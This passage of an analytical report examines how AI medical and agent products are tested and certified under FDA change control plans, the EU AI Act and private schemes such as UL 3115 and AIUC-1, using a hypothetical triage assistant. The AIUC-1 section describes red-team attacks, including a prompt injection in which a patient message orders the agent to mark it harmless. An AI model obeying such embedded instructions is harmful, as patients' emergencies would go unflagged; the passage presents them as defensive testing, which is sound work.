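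The plan for the message assistant requires 1,000 new emergencies for each test, but the clinics receive only 80 a week, so collecting them takes twelve and a half weeks. Each test would use nearly all of a quarter's emergencies and leave almost none for retraining. A maker with many customers can manage this, but a small one would have to retrain less often or accept a weaker test, for instance by reusing old messages.

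Repeated updates also make it more likely that a bad version will eventually pass. A version that misses exactly 1% of emergencies has a 2.9% chance of passing this test. If the maker retrained every quarter for five years and all twenty versions were that bad, the chance of at least one passing would be 44%.

Small losses can add up too. If the protocol compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a miss rate 0.1 percentage points higher each time, ten updates could add a full point. The fixed limit of four misses prevents this. The FDA has a similar safeguard for competitors. A maker who claims equivalence to a device with a plan has to compare its product with the version the agency originally authorised, not a version later changed under the plan.

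The main weakness is that the maker runs the tests and decides whether the new version has passed. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that helps makers with FDA applications, describes a plan as getting "your tests pre-approved". The FDA approves the test before anyone knows the result, so the maker can't choose a convenient pass mark afterwards. But if the maker scores the messages carelessly, the agency may not find out until an inspection. FDA Law Blog raises the question of whether the agency will refuse plans from makers who have already failed to control their design changes properly.

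### Monitoring as a recommendation

A change control plan covers changes the maker decides to make. For changes in patients, guidelines and hospital equipment, which the maker doesn't decide, the January 2025 draft recommends monitoring after release. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* reports the agency's reasoning that testing before release may not fully control the risks, because makers don't control the places where people use their devices. The FDA adds that data drift doesn't always endanger patients, so makers should work out its effect on their own device.

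The FDA doesn't usually require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) device, according to MedTech Dive, but makers who choose to monitor should describe their methods in the application. The agency can require a plan as a "special control" for a type of device on the de novo route, or as a condition of premarket approval. Since most AI devices come through 510(k), most of their makers can decide whether to monitor.

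Every maker has some duties, including reporting adverse events and keeping a quality system, but these are a poor substitute for monitoring. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz points out that after release, the quality rules require new checks when the design changes, but performance can drift without a design change. Adverse event reports depend on someone connecting the harm with the product, and a nurse who discovers a missed emergency on Monday may attribute it to the weekend rather than to the AI assistant.

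The FDA has somewhat more leverage over a device with an authorised change control plan. The 2022 law allows the agency to require notification if the device doesn't work as intended under its plan, and to set performance requirements for the changes.

### Which premises the FDA checks

The scheme touches all six premises of the argument from test to use, but unevenly:

| Premise | What the FDA's scheme covers |
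|---|---|
| Enough cases for the claimed failure rate | Reviewers see the test results. The maker proposes the pass mark, and the FDA accepts or rejects it. |
| The same case gives the same result | The draft recommends repeatability tests where feasible. |
| Someone can recognise failures in time | Reviewers look at the user interface and labelling, which say little about which cases will fail. |
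| The test matches use | The FDA wants representative data from sites not used in training. |
| Nothing changes unnoticed | The plan controls the maker's own changes. Monitoring for other changes is usually voluntary. |
| Someone competent and independent has checked | FDA staff review the evidence, but the maker produces it. |

The fourth premise gets the most direct attention. For the fifth, the change control plan is a real improvement on a single test before release, because it also specifies the next test. But a maker could follow its plan perfectly for years while the assistant got steadily worse because patients had started writing differently.

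### Questions about drift

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025) acknowledges that makers test many such devices mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, methods that aren't designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions.

The FDA asked what makers and hospitals measure and over what period, what data they rely on and how they handle gaps in it, and how they divide the work between experts and automated checks. Its questions about drift covered what triggers a closer look at a device, how people define a loss of performance and how they respond to it.

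The request for comment created no duties. The FDA stated that it was for discussion only and did not communicate proposed or final expectations. A hospital therefore can't cite it when asking a supplier for monitoring data. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

In the FDA's funding law for fiscal 2026, Congress gave the agency 90 days to report whether it needs new authority to oversee AI devices after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, some people are calling for new powers to monitor performance, while others think the existing ones are flexible enough.

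A discussion paper on generative devices repeated much of the 2025 request in August 2026. It drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber also wants the rules to reflect what hospitals can manage.

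Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are looser than they should be. She said large academic hospitals check their AI tools closely, but that nobody has settled who must make sure performance doesn't decline. She thinks suppliers are responsible for selling products that keep working, but that they don't always do so. If she is right, small clinics are the most exposed, because they have too few staff to run their own checks and too few cases to notice a decline quickly.

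### What is known about authorised devices

The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026 and more than 1,500 by September. Those totals don't show how many of the devices have a change control plan, but Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has accepted such plans on all three routes to market.

Most of the authorised devices are for radiology, cardiology or neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service. A hospital can't assume that the maker of an authorised device tested it prospectively, meaning on cases collected after the study was set up. The FDA's 2025 request describes tests on old data and fixed benchmarks as the main evidence for many devices.

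Recalls can't be used to count the devices that have drifted, because a decline in performance that nobody notices doesn't lead to a recall. An FDA pilot called TEMPO may produce better evidence about performance in use. MedTech Dive reports that it lets companies collect data from real use while they are exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

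### Products that write their own answers

A change control plan works best when the maker can specify the product's outputs and what counts as a correct result. A generative product, such as a chatbot that replies to patients, can produce an answer nobody has listed in advance. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI device. But Innolitics points to an UpDoc product that the agency cleared in December 2025, which uses a language model for the conversation with a fixed protocol behind it. The two accounts may simply define a generative device differently. UpDoc's design avoids much of the difficulty, because testers can check a fixed protocol like any other software.

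FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the August 2026 discussion paper, tries to address the rest. Like the 2025 request, it sets no policy. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) explains that the paper draws on a comparison with medical schools. They test students on a range of skills rather than on every case they will meet, then let them practise under supervision.

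The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the product acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A product that advises whether chest pain calls for a trip to the emergency department would need a lot of evidence, even though it only gives information. The message assistant would also need a fairly large amount, and more if it were allowed to close messages.

The product would first undergo benchmark tests of up to ten kinds of ability. One test covers repeated runs and reworded questions, and in another, false confidence counts as a safety failure. These two would check the second and third premises more directly than the 2025 draft does. The maker would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, using methods that range from tests on old patient records to a prospective study. One option is "shadow deployment", in which the product runs on real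 cases but staff don't see its answers.

The paper doesn't settle what the pass mark should be. Lenz objects that it doesn't discuss how makers should derive acceptance criteria for a product whose outputs vary, and thinks this question should come first. The FDA suggests comparing some products with a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. That is reasonable for a drafted reply with several acceptable versions, but it could be too lenient for emergencies. If the median nurse misses 3% of emergencies, an assistant that also misses 3% would pass, even though the clinics allow only 1%.

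Changes are also harder to control. A maker can't list specific modifications in advance if another company owns the language model and may suddenly replace it. The product would then contain a change that nobody had tested under the plan. The FDA asks whether contracts and technical controls could prevent this. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, including promises to announce updates, but recognises that they have little incentive to do so.

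Formal rules may take a while. The FDA plans to publish draft guidance on generative AI devices in fiscal 2027, but Covington notes that the agency's guidance for earlier kinds of AI came years after its first discussion paper.

### How much evidence should come first?

The most contested idea in the 2026 paper is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, argues strongly for it. A study done months before launch covers one version and one group of patients, and its cost can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Monitoring covers the product people use and can catch failures that nobody predicted.

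Delay can also harm patients. Suppose that without the assistant, all 80 weekly emergencies, or 4,160 a year, wait until someone has time to read them. An assistant that misses 5% would leave 208 a year waiting, and one that misses 1% would leave about 42. Holding back the first for a year to prove the second would leave 3,952 more emergencies waiting that year, while the second would then reduce the number waiting by only about 166 a year compared with the first.

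But the result depends on what the nurses do now. If they skim the queue and already find 97% of emergencies quickly, about 125 a year are left waiting. If they stop skimming once the assistant arrives, the version that misses 5% will leave more emergencies waiting than before. The FDA's reviewers would need evidence before release of how nurses work with and without the assistant, which a test of the software alone can't provide.

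There is also good reason to doubt that monitoring will make up for thin evidence. Monitoring finds failures after they have reached patients. At the clinics, the miss rate could double and go unnoticed for about three months, and most makers aren't required to monitor at all. A company that already has paying customers has less reason to look for failures. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered a similar trade before, for questions about effectiveness, and in her experience has been reluctant to follow through.

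For a product like the message assistant, the case for requiring more evidence before release seems stronger, because the evidence is easy to collect. The clinics could run the assistant in shadow mode for about eight weeks, with no one relying on it, and test it on about 630 emergencies. Missing no more than two would support the 1% claim for their own patients. Physicians would have to read about 8,000 messages. Accepting less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterwards makes more sense for harms too rare to show up in any affordable study, where waiting would add little. Even then, the FDA would have to make monitoring a condition of sale and set a failure limit in advance, and Lenz thinks the agency's ideas for control after release may require new legal powers.

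## Consistent performance as a legal duty under the EU AI Act

Most makers of AI medical devices in the United States can decide whether to monitor performance after release, but European law will make monitoring compulsory. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, requires "high-risk" AI systems to perform consistently for as long as they are in use. These rules were due to apply in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

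An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Annex I lists laws on products such as lifts and medical devices. An AI system that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product law requires an outside assessment of the product.

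The message assistant probably qualifies both ways, because it would be a medical device that needs an outside assessment and Annex III includes systems for emergency patient triage. The August 2028 date applies under the product laws, but the assistant's maker would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

### What the maker has to test and declare

Article 9 requires the maker to test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the maker has set in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose. These thresholds resemble the pass marks in an American change control plan, but for many systems only the maker has to approve them before release.

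Suppose two makers each fix a threshold in advance. One requires its assistant to flag 299 emergencies without a miss, and the other allows up to five misses in 100. An assistant that misses 8% of emergencies has practically no chance of passing the first test and an 18% chance of passing the second. An authority could object that the second threshold doesn't suit a tool for finding emergencies, but the Act sets no number that it could cite.

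The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The maker must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory text, links the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

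"Consistently" here most naturally refers to the level of performance over time, which is closer to an absence of drift than to giving the same result for the same case. An assistant that misses a random 1% of emergencies every month would be consistent in this sense.

The Act doesn't specify how much a system's performance may change. If the instructions declare a miss rate of 0.8% and the clinics measure 1.1% a year later, lawyers could argue either way about whether the system still complies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, interprets robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to performance. This interpretation leaves open how large a disruption the system has to withstand.

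Article 15 also requires makers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The message assistant would have this problem if it kept learning only from the messages it had flagged, because the emergencies it missed would never enter its training data.

### Who assesses the system

Before selling a high-risk system, the maker has to complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that it meets the legal requirements. Article 43 determines who carries it out:

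| Kind of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most Annex III uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | The maker |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | An outside body, unless the maker has fully applied harmonised standards and chooses to assess the system itself |
| Products under the Annex I laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law specifies |

In a self-assessment, or first-party check, the maker checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process, then signs a declaration. No outsider has to see the test results before the product goes on sale. National market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation afterwards, but they may never review a particular product.

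The outside bodies are called notified bodies, because national authorities designate them and notify the Commission. They can examine the test data, ask for more tests and run their own if the maker's are unsatisfactory. The Omnibus also extended the procedure's periodic audits to Annex I products, so notified bodies that assess these products will audit the maker after release and can test the system again during an audit.

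If a system is high-risk in both ways, as the message assistant probably is, the maker follows the procedure in the product law. A notified body for medical devices would therefore check the assistant against the AI Act too. Bodies that already assess devices can do this at first under their existing status, but they have to apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. The application must list the kinds of technology they can assess, with separate codes for generative AI, agents and software that classifies text.

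Harmonised standards, the official technical standards that support the Act, also affect how much outside checking products get. Some product laws let makers who follow such standards assess their own products. Under the Omnibus, a maker of a high-risk AI product can do this only if it has also applied standards, or substitutes written by the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for the system. Most of those standards don't exist yet. Once they do, some makers of biometric systems and other products will no longer need an outside body.

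### When a change needs a new assessment

A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. The Act defines it as a change after release that the maker did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. For the message assistant, this would probably work out as follows:

| What happens | New assessment? |
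|---|---|
| The maker retrains the assistant every quarter, as the first assessment described | No |
| The supplier replaces the language model without warning | Yes, if the change affects compliance |
| The maker lets the assistant close harmless messages | Yes, because the intended purpose changes |
| Patients start writing differently | No, because the assistant hasn't changed |

The second case is difficult because the maker has to notice the new model and then test whether compliance has suffered. The Act requires a written agreement in which the supplier promises the information and technical access that the maker needs to comply. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. A promise to announce new versions seems to belong in such an agreement, but the Act doesn't mention one.

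If the clinics themselves made a substantial modification, they would take over the maker's legal duties. The original maker would have to tell them about known limitations and ways the assistant can fail, and give them access for testing.

Because a change in the patients never counts as a modification, the Act deals with it through monitoring.

### Monitoring after release

Under Article 72, the maker of a high-risk system must actively and systematically collect data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the maker to judge whether the system still meets the requirements. If the system doesn't meet them, the maker must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The clinics must also monitor the assistant in use and report problems to the maker.

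The maker writes the monitoring plan. The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template, but the Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The stated aim is to let makers adapt monitoring to their own organisations.

That flexibility could produce very weak plans. If the maker has physicians review 20 random messages a month, they will see about 19 emergencies a year. Even if the miss rate triples from 1% to 3%, there is a 56% chance that they find no misses in a year. An authority could argue that such data don't allow the maker to judge compliance, but the law sets no minimum sample size to support that argument.

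### Which premises the Act covers

The Act's procedures best support the fifth of the six premises in the argument from test to use, which is that someone catches changes. The Act requires monitoring for every high-risk system, and the maker can't put a substantially modified system into use without a new assessment.

The Act also addresses the fourth premise, that test conditions match conditions of use. Test data must be sufficiently representative of the people and setting the system is intended for. The Omnibus extends the Act's procedure for testing in real conditions before release, originally available only for Annex III uses, to makers of medical devices and most other Annex I products.

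On the third premise, the Act requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that can affect accuracy, and the people supervising the system must be able to understand its limits. If the maker knows that the assistant does badly on messages from relatives, the clinics should therefore learn this too. The Act doesn't require a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones.

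The Act covers the first two premises less fully. The maker must set a threshold but can choose how many cases to test, and no article expressly requires it to run the same case twice. Whether the Act requires an independent check, the sixth premise, depends on the kind of system. The message assistant would probably get one before release, while software that rejects job applicants would not.

### Harmonised standards and their delay

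The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write the standards. It reviews each one and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A maker that follows a standard listed there gets a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements it covers. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to show that the product does not comply. A maker can use other methods, but then has to justify them itself.

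The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness, risk management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026.

The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, it took legal effect on 14 October, after its reference appeared in the Official Journal. The other standards were still in development in late October.

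EN 18286 covers how a company governs, documents and controls its work on AI systems, and the consistency it promotes is in how companies develop and maintain them. The assistant's maker could follow the standard perfectly and still have no agreed method for measuring missed emergencies. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates in claiming that the standard "changes everything".

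### Why there are no numerical limits

Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but the Act doesn't specify a failure rate, a sample size or an acceptable amount of drift.

In their February 2026 white paper, Bisconti and Galisai explain why numbers are hard to write into a standard. Independent laboratories have to get similar results from the same test, but AI models vary from run to run, and a small change in the test data can lower a score sharply. Models also change often, and repeating the full evaluation each time may cost too much. The harm a system does also depends on the people around it. For example, if a program that predicts equipment failures gives false alarms, operators may learn to ignore its warnings.

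Bisconti and Galisai propose defining reproducibility as the stability of measured properties. A laboratory would first fix the random seeds and software versions to get a baseline, then vary the conditions as they vary in use and report how much the results change. For example, the assistant might miss 0.8% of emergencies at baseline, 0.9% on busy servers and 1.5% when the testers reword the messages. Two laboratories could agree on all three figures and still disagree about whether 1.5% is too high.

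They propose setting the limits separately for each kind of product. General standards would define the tests, and a "profile" for clinical tools would add the minimum shares of emergencies the tool must detect and of harmless cases it must not flag, for a stated range of prevalence. A profile for trains could use the same tests with quite different limits.

This seems right for failure rates, because nobody writing a general standard could know how long unflagged messages wait at the clinics. But it doesn't explain why there should be no general rule on sample size or uncertainty, since the arithmetic is the same for trains and clinics. A maker who tests 50 emergencies without a miss can declare that the assistant caught 100% of them, although the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 5.8%. A general standard could require makers to declare that bound, both overall and separately for important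 groups such as messages from relatives, without setting a maximum. Bisconti and Galisai already recommend confidence intervals for safety-related measures.

Limits for each kind of product will also take time. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that help makers comply with both the Act and the product laws, but these are supposed to build on the general standards, most of which are unfinished. A poorly chosen limit could be worse than none. If a clinical standard allowed 3% of emergencies to go unflagged, an assistant that missed 2.9% would be presumed to conform, and an authority that thought this dangerous would have to prove that it was.

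Choosing a limit partly means deciding how much harm to tolerate, so it matters who sits on the committees. One complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions, called for the committees to publish their minutes and working documents and for a better balance of interests in standard-setting. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in adopting the AI standards. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has since called on the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026).

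### Two readings of the delay

The Omnibus justifies the new dates by the lack of standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. It argues that enforcing the rules on time would have added costs that outweighed the benefit of keeping the original date. Makers would have had to devise their own evidence of compliance, and assessors would have had to judge each case without a common method. Biometric companies that planned to assess themselves would have needed an outside body, when the system for designating such bodies was also running late. On this view, making the duty workable takes an extra 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for products.

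The other reading is that people lose protection for more than a year because committees missed their deadlines. Much of what the Act requires doesn't depend on a European standard. A maker can already set a threshold in advance, test its product on 299 emergencies and check a sample of messages every month. Patients are less exposed than job applicants because medical device law still applies during the delay, while recruitment software has no equivalent product law.

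The delay also enlarges an exemption. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start don't have to comply until their design changes significantly, and the Omnibus makes clear that the date of the first unit sold counts for all later units of the same model. If a company sells its first copy of a recruitment program to a private employer in November 2027, it can still sell the same design to private employers in 2031 without meeting the Act's requirements on accuracy or monitoring. If the program starts to perform badly, the company also has a reason not to improve it, because a significant change to the design would end the exemption.

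The case for the delay therefore depends on what CEN and CENELEC produce with the extra time. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will start even if the standards are late again. The exemption is harder to defend, because missing standards can't justify exempting old products once the standards exist. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes, and the EU could have set a similar deadline for other systems.

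## Private certificates and the independence of testers

In Europe, the maker of recruitment software may assess its own product. In the United States, FDA reviewers mostly read evidence that the device's maker produced. A maker that wants an outside assessment, or whose customers require one, can buy a private certificate. For the clinics, such a certificate can support the sixth premise of the argument from test to use, that someone competent and independent has checked. How much it helps depends on what the certifier examined and who paid for the certificate.

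### Certifying a process and certifying a product

Suppose three makers of message assistants each show the clinics a certificate. The first maker has one for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit in which the auditors first read the documents that set out the management system, then check whether the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years.

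Such an audit might confirm that the maker keeps a list of risks, tests each update by a written procedure and names someone to approve it. A maker could do all of this and still have an assistant that misses 5% of emergencies. The certificate still has some value, because a maker that records its changes is more likely to notice a bad one.

The second maker's certificate is for UL 3115, which covers a product, and the third's is for AIUC-1, which covers a particular AI agent. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, recommends that companies combine the last kind with ISO/IEC 42001, because one examines the agent and the other the organisation around it. (He works for Schellman, a firm that audits for both.)

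| | ISO/IEC 42001 | UL 3115 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | How an organisation manages AI | One version of a product, for one use | A particular AI agent |
| Who wrote the requirements | International standards bodies | The company that certifies | The company that certifies |
| What assessors examine | Documents, then the system in practice | The maker's documents | Controls and records, plus simulated attacks on the agent |
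| Valid for | Three years | A point in time, with later recertification | Twelve months |

A product's certificate may not include any measurement of what the product does. Of these three, only AIUC-1 has the certifier run tests, and those tests are mostly attacks, so none would give the clinics a miss rate for ordinary messages.

### UL 3115

UL Solutions, an American company best known for testing electrical goods, published UL 3115 on 31 October 2025 (UL Solutions, 2025). It is an "outline of investigation", a set of criteria the company writes for technologies with no established UL standard. The criteria apply to almost any product that contains AI. UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* gives examples ranging from circuit breakers and heating controls to customer-service chatbots. Assessors are supposed to use UL 3115 alongside the standards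 for each kind of product.

The criteria have three parts. The technical part covers robustness and reliability, risk management, quality management, and AI functions that keep equipment safe. The ethical part covers bias and privacy, and the governance part covers data collection, documentation and management over the product's life. Reliability is only one of these topics, and a certificate can't show how much weight reliability got.

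An evaluation can have six steps:

1. The company and the maker agree on the product's intended use and its AI functions.
2. They settle which requirements apply.
3. Assessors look at the product and its interface, including any way for users to override it.
4. They review how the maker manages quality and risk.
5. They review the design and the evidence from testing.
6. They report their findings, support the maker in fixing problems and, where applicable, decide on the certificate.

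UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates on 12 March 2026. One covers an AI agent in Qcells' energy management system for data centres, which forecasts supply and demand and advises the operators. The other covers Omniconn Platform 4.0, which monitors and controls equipment in buildings. UL Solutions says the assessments "confirmed the robustness, reliability, transparency and accountability" of both systems, but its announcement includes no test results. A buyer can't work out an upper bound on how often either product fails without knowing the number of test cases, the number of failures and the test conditions.

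UL Solutions may not have run any tests itself. In the company's *Building Trust in AI* (2026), an interview from May, chief scientist Robert Slone says UL currently delivers the service "entirely through document review". He later says "we test how a system responds under different conditions", which is hard to reconcile with the first statement. Most likely, the makers run the tests and UL's assessors read the results, as the fifth step suggests.

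In ISO/IEC's terms, this is a third-party check of first-party evidence. The assessor can notice when a maker claims a 1% miss rate after testing only 50 emergencies, but probably can't tell whether the maker tested twenty versions and submitted the file for the one with the luckiest results, or whether its staff scored some misses as successes. To find those problems, the assessor would have to run the product on cases of its own.

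Slone himself cautions that a certificate doesn't mean the product is free of risk.

### AIUC-1

The AIUC-1 certificate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up. Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that the company launched in July 2025 and planned to offer standards, audits and insurance together. The voice-software company ElevenLabs was the first to earn the certificate.

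AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a submission to an international body that monitors the financial system, reproduces the version of 15 July 2026. It has 51 requirements in force, and four of them come under reliability:

- The vendor must have safeguards against hallucinated outputs, meaning ones the agent made up.
- Outside experts must test for such outputs at least every three months.
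- The vendor must stop the agent from using its software tools for unauthorised actions, restricted information or decisions beyond its intended scope.
- Outside experts must test the agent's use of tools at least every three months.

The standard suggests ways to meet its requirements, such as flagging low-confidence answers, requiring sources for factual claims and capping the transactions an agent can make. A tester checking a refund agent would try to get it to pay a refund it isn't authorized to approve.

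This idea of reliability is much narrower than the probability that a product does what it should. If the message assistant reads "chest tight since lunch" and doesn't flag it, it hasn't made anything up or misused a tool, so the failure falls outside all four requirements. Another requirement covers tests for customer-defined risks, and the clinics could use it to include this failure, but they would have to ask for missed emergencies to be on the list before testing starts.

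The four requirements also set no minimum number of cases and no maximum failure rate, and they do not require running the same case twice. Two measures would help with the third and fifth premises but are optional: alerts that send high-risk outputs to a person, and monitoring across the agent's risk categories.

Another part of the standard directs vendors to define which changes need formal approval, and gives a 10% change in evaluation performance as an example. An update that cut the share of emergencies the assistant caught from 99% to 91% would fall below that threshold, since performance would drop by about 8%, but the assistant would miss nine times as many emergencies. Vendors can set a stricter limit, and for rare but serious errors they should base it on how often those errors occur.

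#### How the certification works

Sigman describes a four-step process that takes most organisations four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's controls, helps the vendor close them, and tests the agent. An outside auditor then examines the evidence and judges whether the agent conforms. AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.

The tests simulate attacks and failures. Some try to make the agent leak data, produce harmful content or call a tool unsafely. Others use prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, a patient might end a message with an order to mark it harmless. Mindgard, which sells security testing, reports in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that the library has more than 5,000 scenarios and grows every quarter. Human testers also try attacks that build up over several steps.

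A certificate lasts twelve months, and the vendor has to complete technical tests every quarter to keep it. Mindgard found no published rule on what happens after a failed quarterly test or on how long the vendor has to fix the problem. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

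Quarterly tests are better than a single test before release, but the model can change between them. The clinics receive about 1,040 emergencies in three months. If a new model arrived the day after a test and raised the miss rate from 1% to 3%, the assistant would miss about 21 more emergencies before the next test. Even then, testing with a library of attacks might not reveal the higher miss rate.

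#### What 5,000 clean simulations would show

Suppose an agent gets through 5,000 simulations without a failure. If the simulations were independent random draws from the agent's normal work, the zero-failure formula would give an upper bound of 3/5,000, or about 1 failure in 1,670 cases. That would be well below the one missed emergency in 100 that the clinics can accept.

But testers choose adversarial cases because they are likely to cause trouble, rather than sampling them from normal work, and nobody knows how often each will occur in use, if it ever does. The assistant could resist every attack and still miss one in twenty ordinary descriptions of a stroke, or it could fail on 50 attacks that no patient will ever send. The result therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the miss rate at the clinics.

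Many of the 5,000 scenarios may also be versions of one another. Mindgard explains that the number describes coverage across kinds of attack, and that one kind can appear in many variations. If so, passing every scenario would be equivalent to passing far fewer than 5,000 independent cases, as with the reworded emergencies.

Real attackers don't choose attacks at random either. If one attack in 1,670 works, someone who tries 1,000 different ones has about a 45% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it. A failure rate averaged over attacks is therefore probably the wrong measure of security.

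The tests are still worth running because a successful attack shows the vendor a fault to fix, and buyers learn that the agent can withstand a set of known attacks. A certified agent may have failed some tests in the first run, so buyers should ask how many attacks succeeded at first and what the vendor changed afterwards. Vendors should have records of both, since the standard calls for them.

### Who earns money from a pass?

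AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and earns money from insurance on certified agents. Zeltser, a security specialist, considers this arrangement the most serious question about the scheme, and cites security researcher Zack Korman's argument that it creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares it with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that needed good ratings paid the agencies that issued them.

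AIUC also helps vendors close gaps before it tests their agents. This makes the agents better, but a failed test would then reflect partly on AIUC's own advice.

The founders reply that the insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict, because it loses money if certified agents cause losses. Rune Kvist, the chief executive, told Goldman that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk", because safer agents could get better terms. He points out that car insurers built crash-test standards and UL grew out of the insurance industry.

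The strength of this reply depends on who pays the claims. According to Mindgard, which cites media reports, AIUC is an intermediary that designs the policies, sets the prices and keeps a commission, while a licensed insurer pays the claims. AIUC may also earn a bonus if losses stay low.

Suppose, using invented figures, that AIUC earns $35,000 in fees and commission from one vendor. If it had to pay a $1 million claim itself, it would lose money on average by certifying any agent with more than a 3.5% chance of causing one. If a partner insurer pays the claim and AIUC only forfeits a $5,000 bonus, AIUC profits from certifying even an agent that is certain to cause a claim. This calculation leaves out the most important consequence for AIUC, which is that an insurer with heavy losses would stop working with it. That threat is real, but slower and less definite than having to pay the claim.

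Some failures would not cost the insurer anything. A vendor can get the certificate without buying the policy, and people won't make a claim for harm they haven't connected with the agent. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* points out that insurers can't effectively reward good behaviour until they can model the risks accurately, which they can't yet do for the most advanced AI.

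Claims data could eventually settle part of the argument. If 2% of uncertified agents and 1% of certified ones caused a claim each year, an insurer would need to follow about 2,300 agents in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Careful vendors may also be more likely to seek a certificate, so a lower claim rate wouldn't prove that certification had reduced the risk. Until someone publishes claims data, buyers have only the argument about incentives, which seems rather weak given the reported commission arrangement.

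UL Solutions has a milder version of the same problem. It wrote UL 3115, certifies products against it and sells advice on AI, though it doesn't appear to insure what it certifies. In its European medical-device work, it bars itself from consulting for customers whose devices it assesses, but the notice explaining this rule doesn't mention UL 3115.

### Who checks the auditors?

National accreditation bodies check the certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB, the American body, accredits Schellman. It also accredits BSI, the British standards company, as do the Dutch and British bodies, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. An accreditation body doesn't sell the certificates, so it has less to lose by suspending a careless certifier.

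The same two firms audit for AIUC-1, but AIUC itself decides which firms may do so. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it was the first approved auditor, and Sensiba, an accounting firm, has provisional status. Their auditors may be just as competent as on an ISO audit, but no outside body could withdraw a lax auditor's approval against AIUC's wishes.

Schellman collects evidence and writes reports, and BSI audits policies, processes and operational controls, but only AIUC runs the technical tests. Hiring a different auditor therefore won't fix a blind spot in the test library. In its submission, AIUC warns more generally that relying on a few assurance providers or methods can cause "correlated false confidence". It also discloses its commercial interest there and asks that assessors make their conflicts of interest public.

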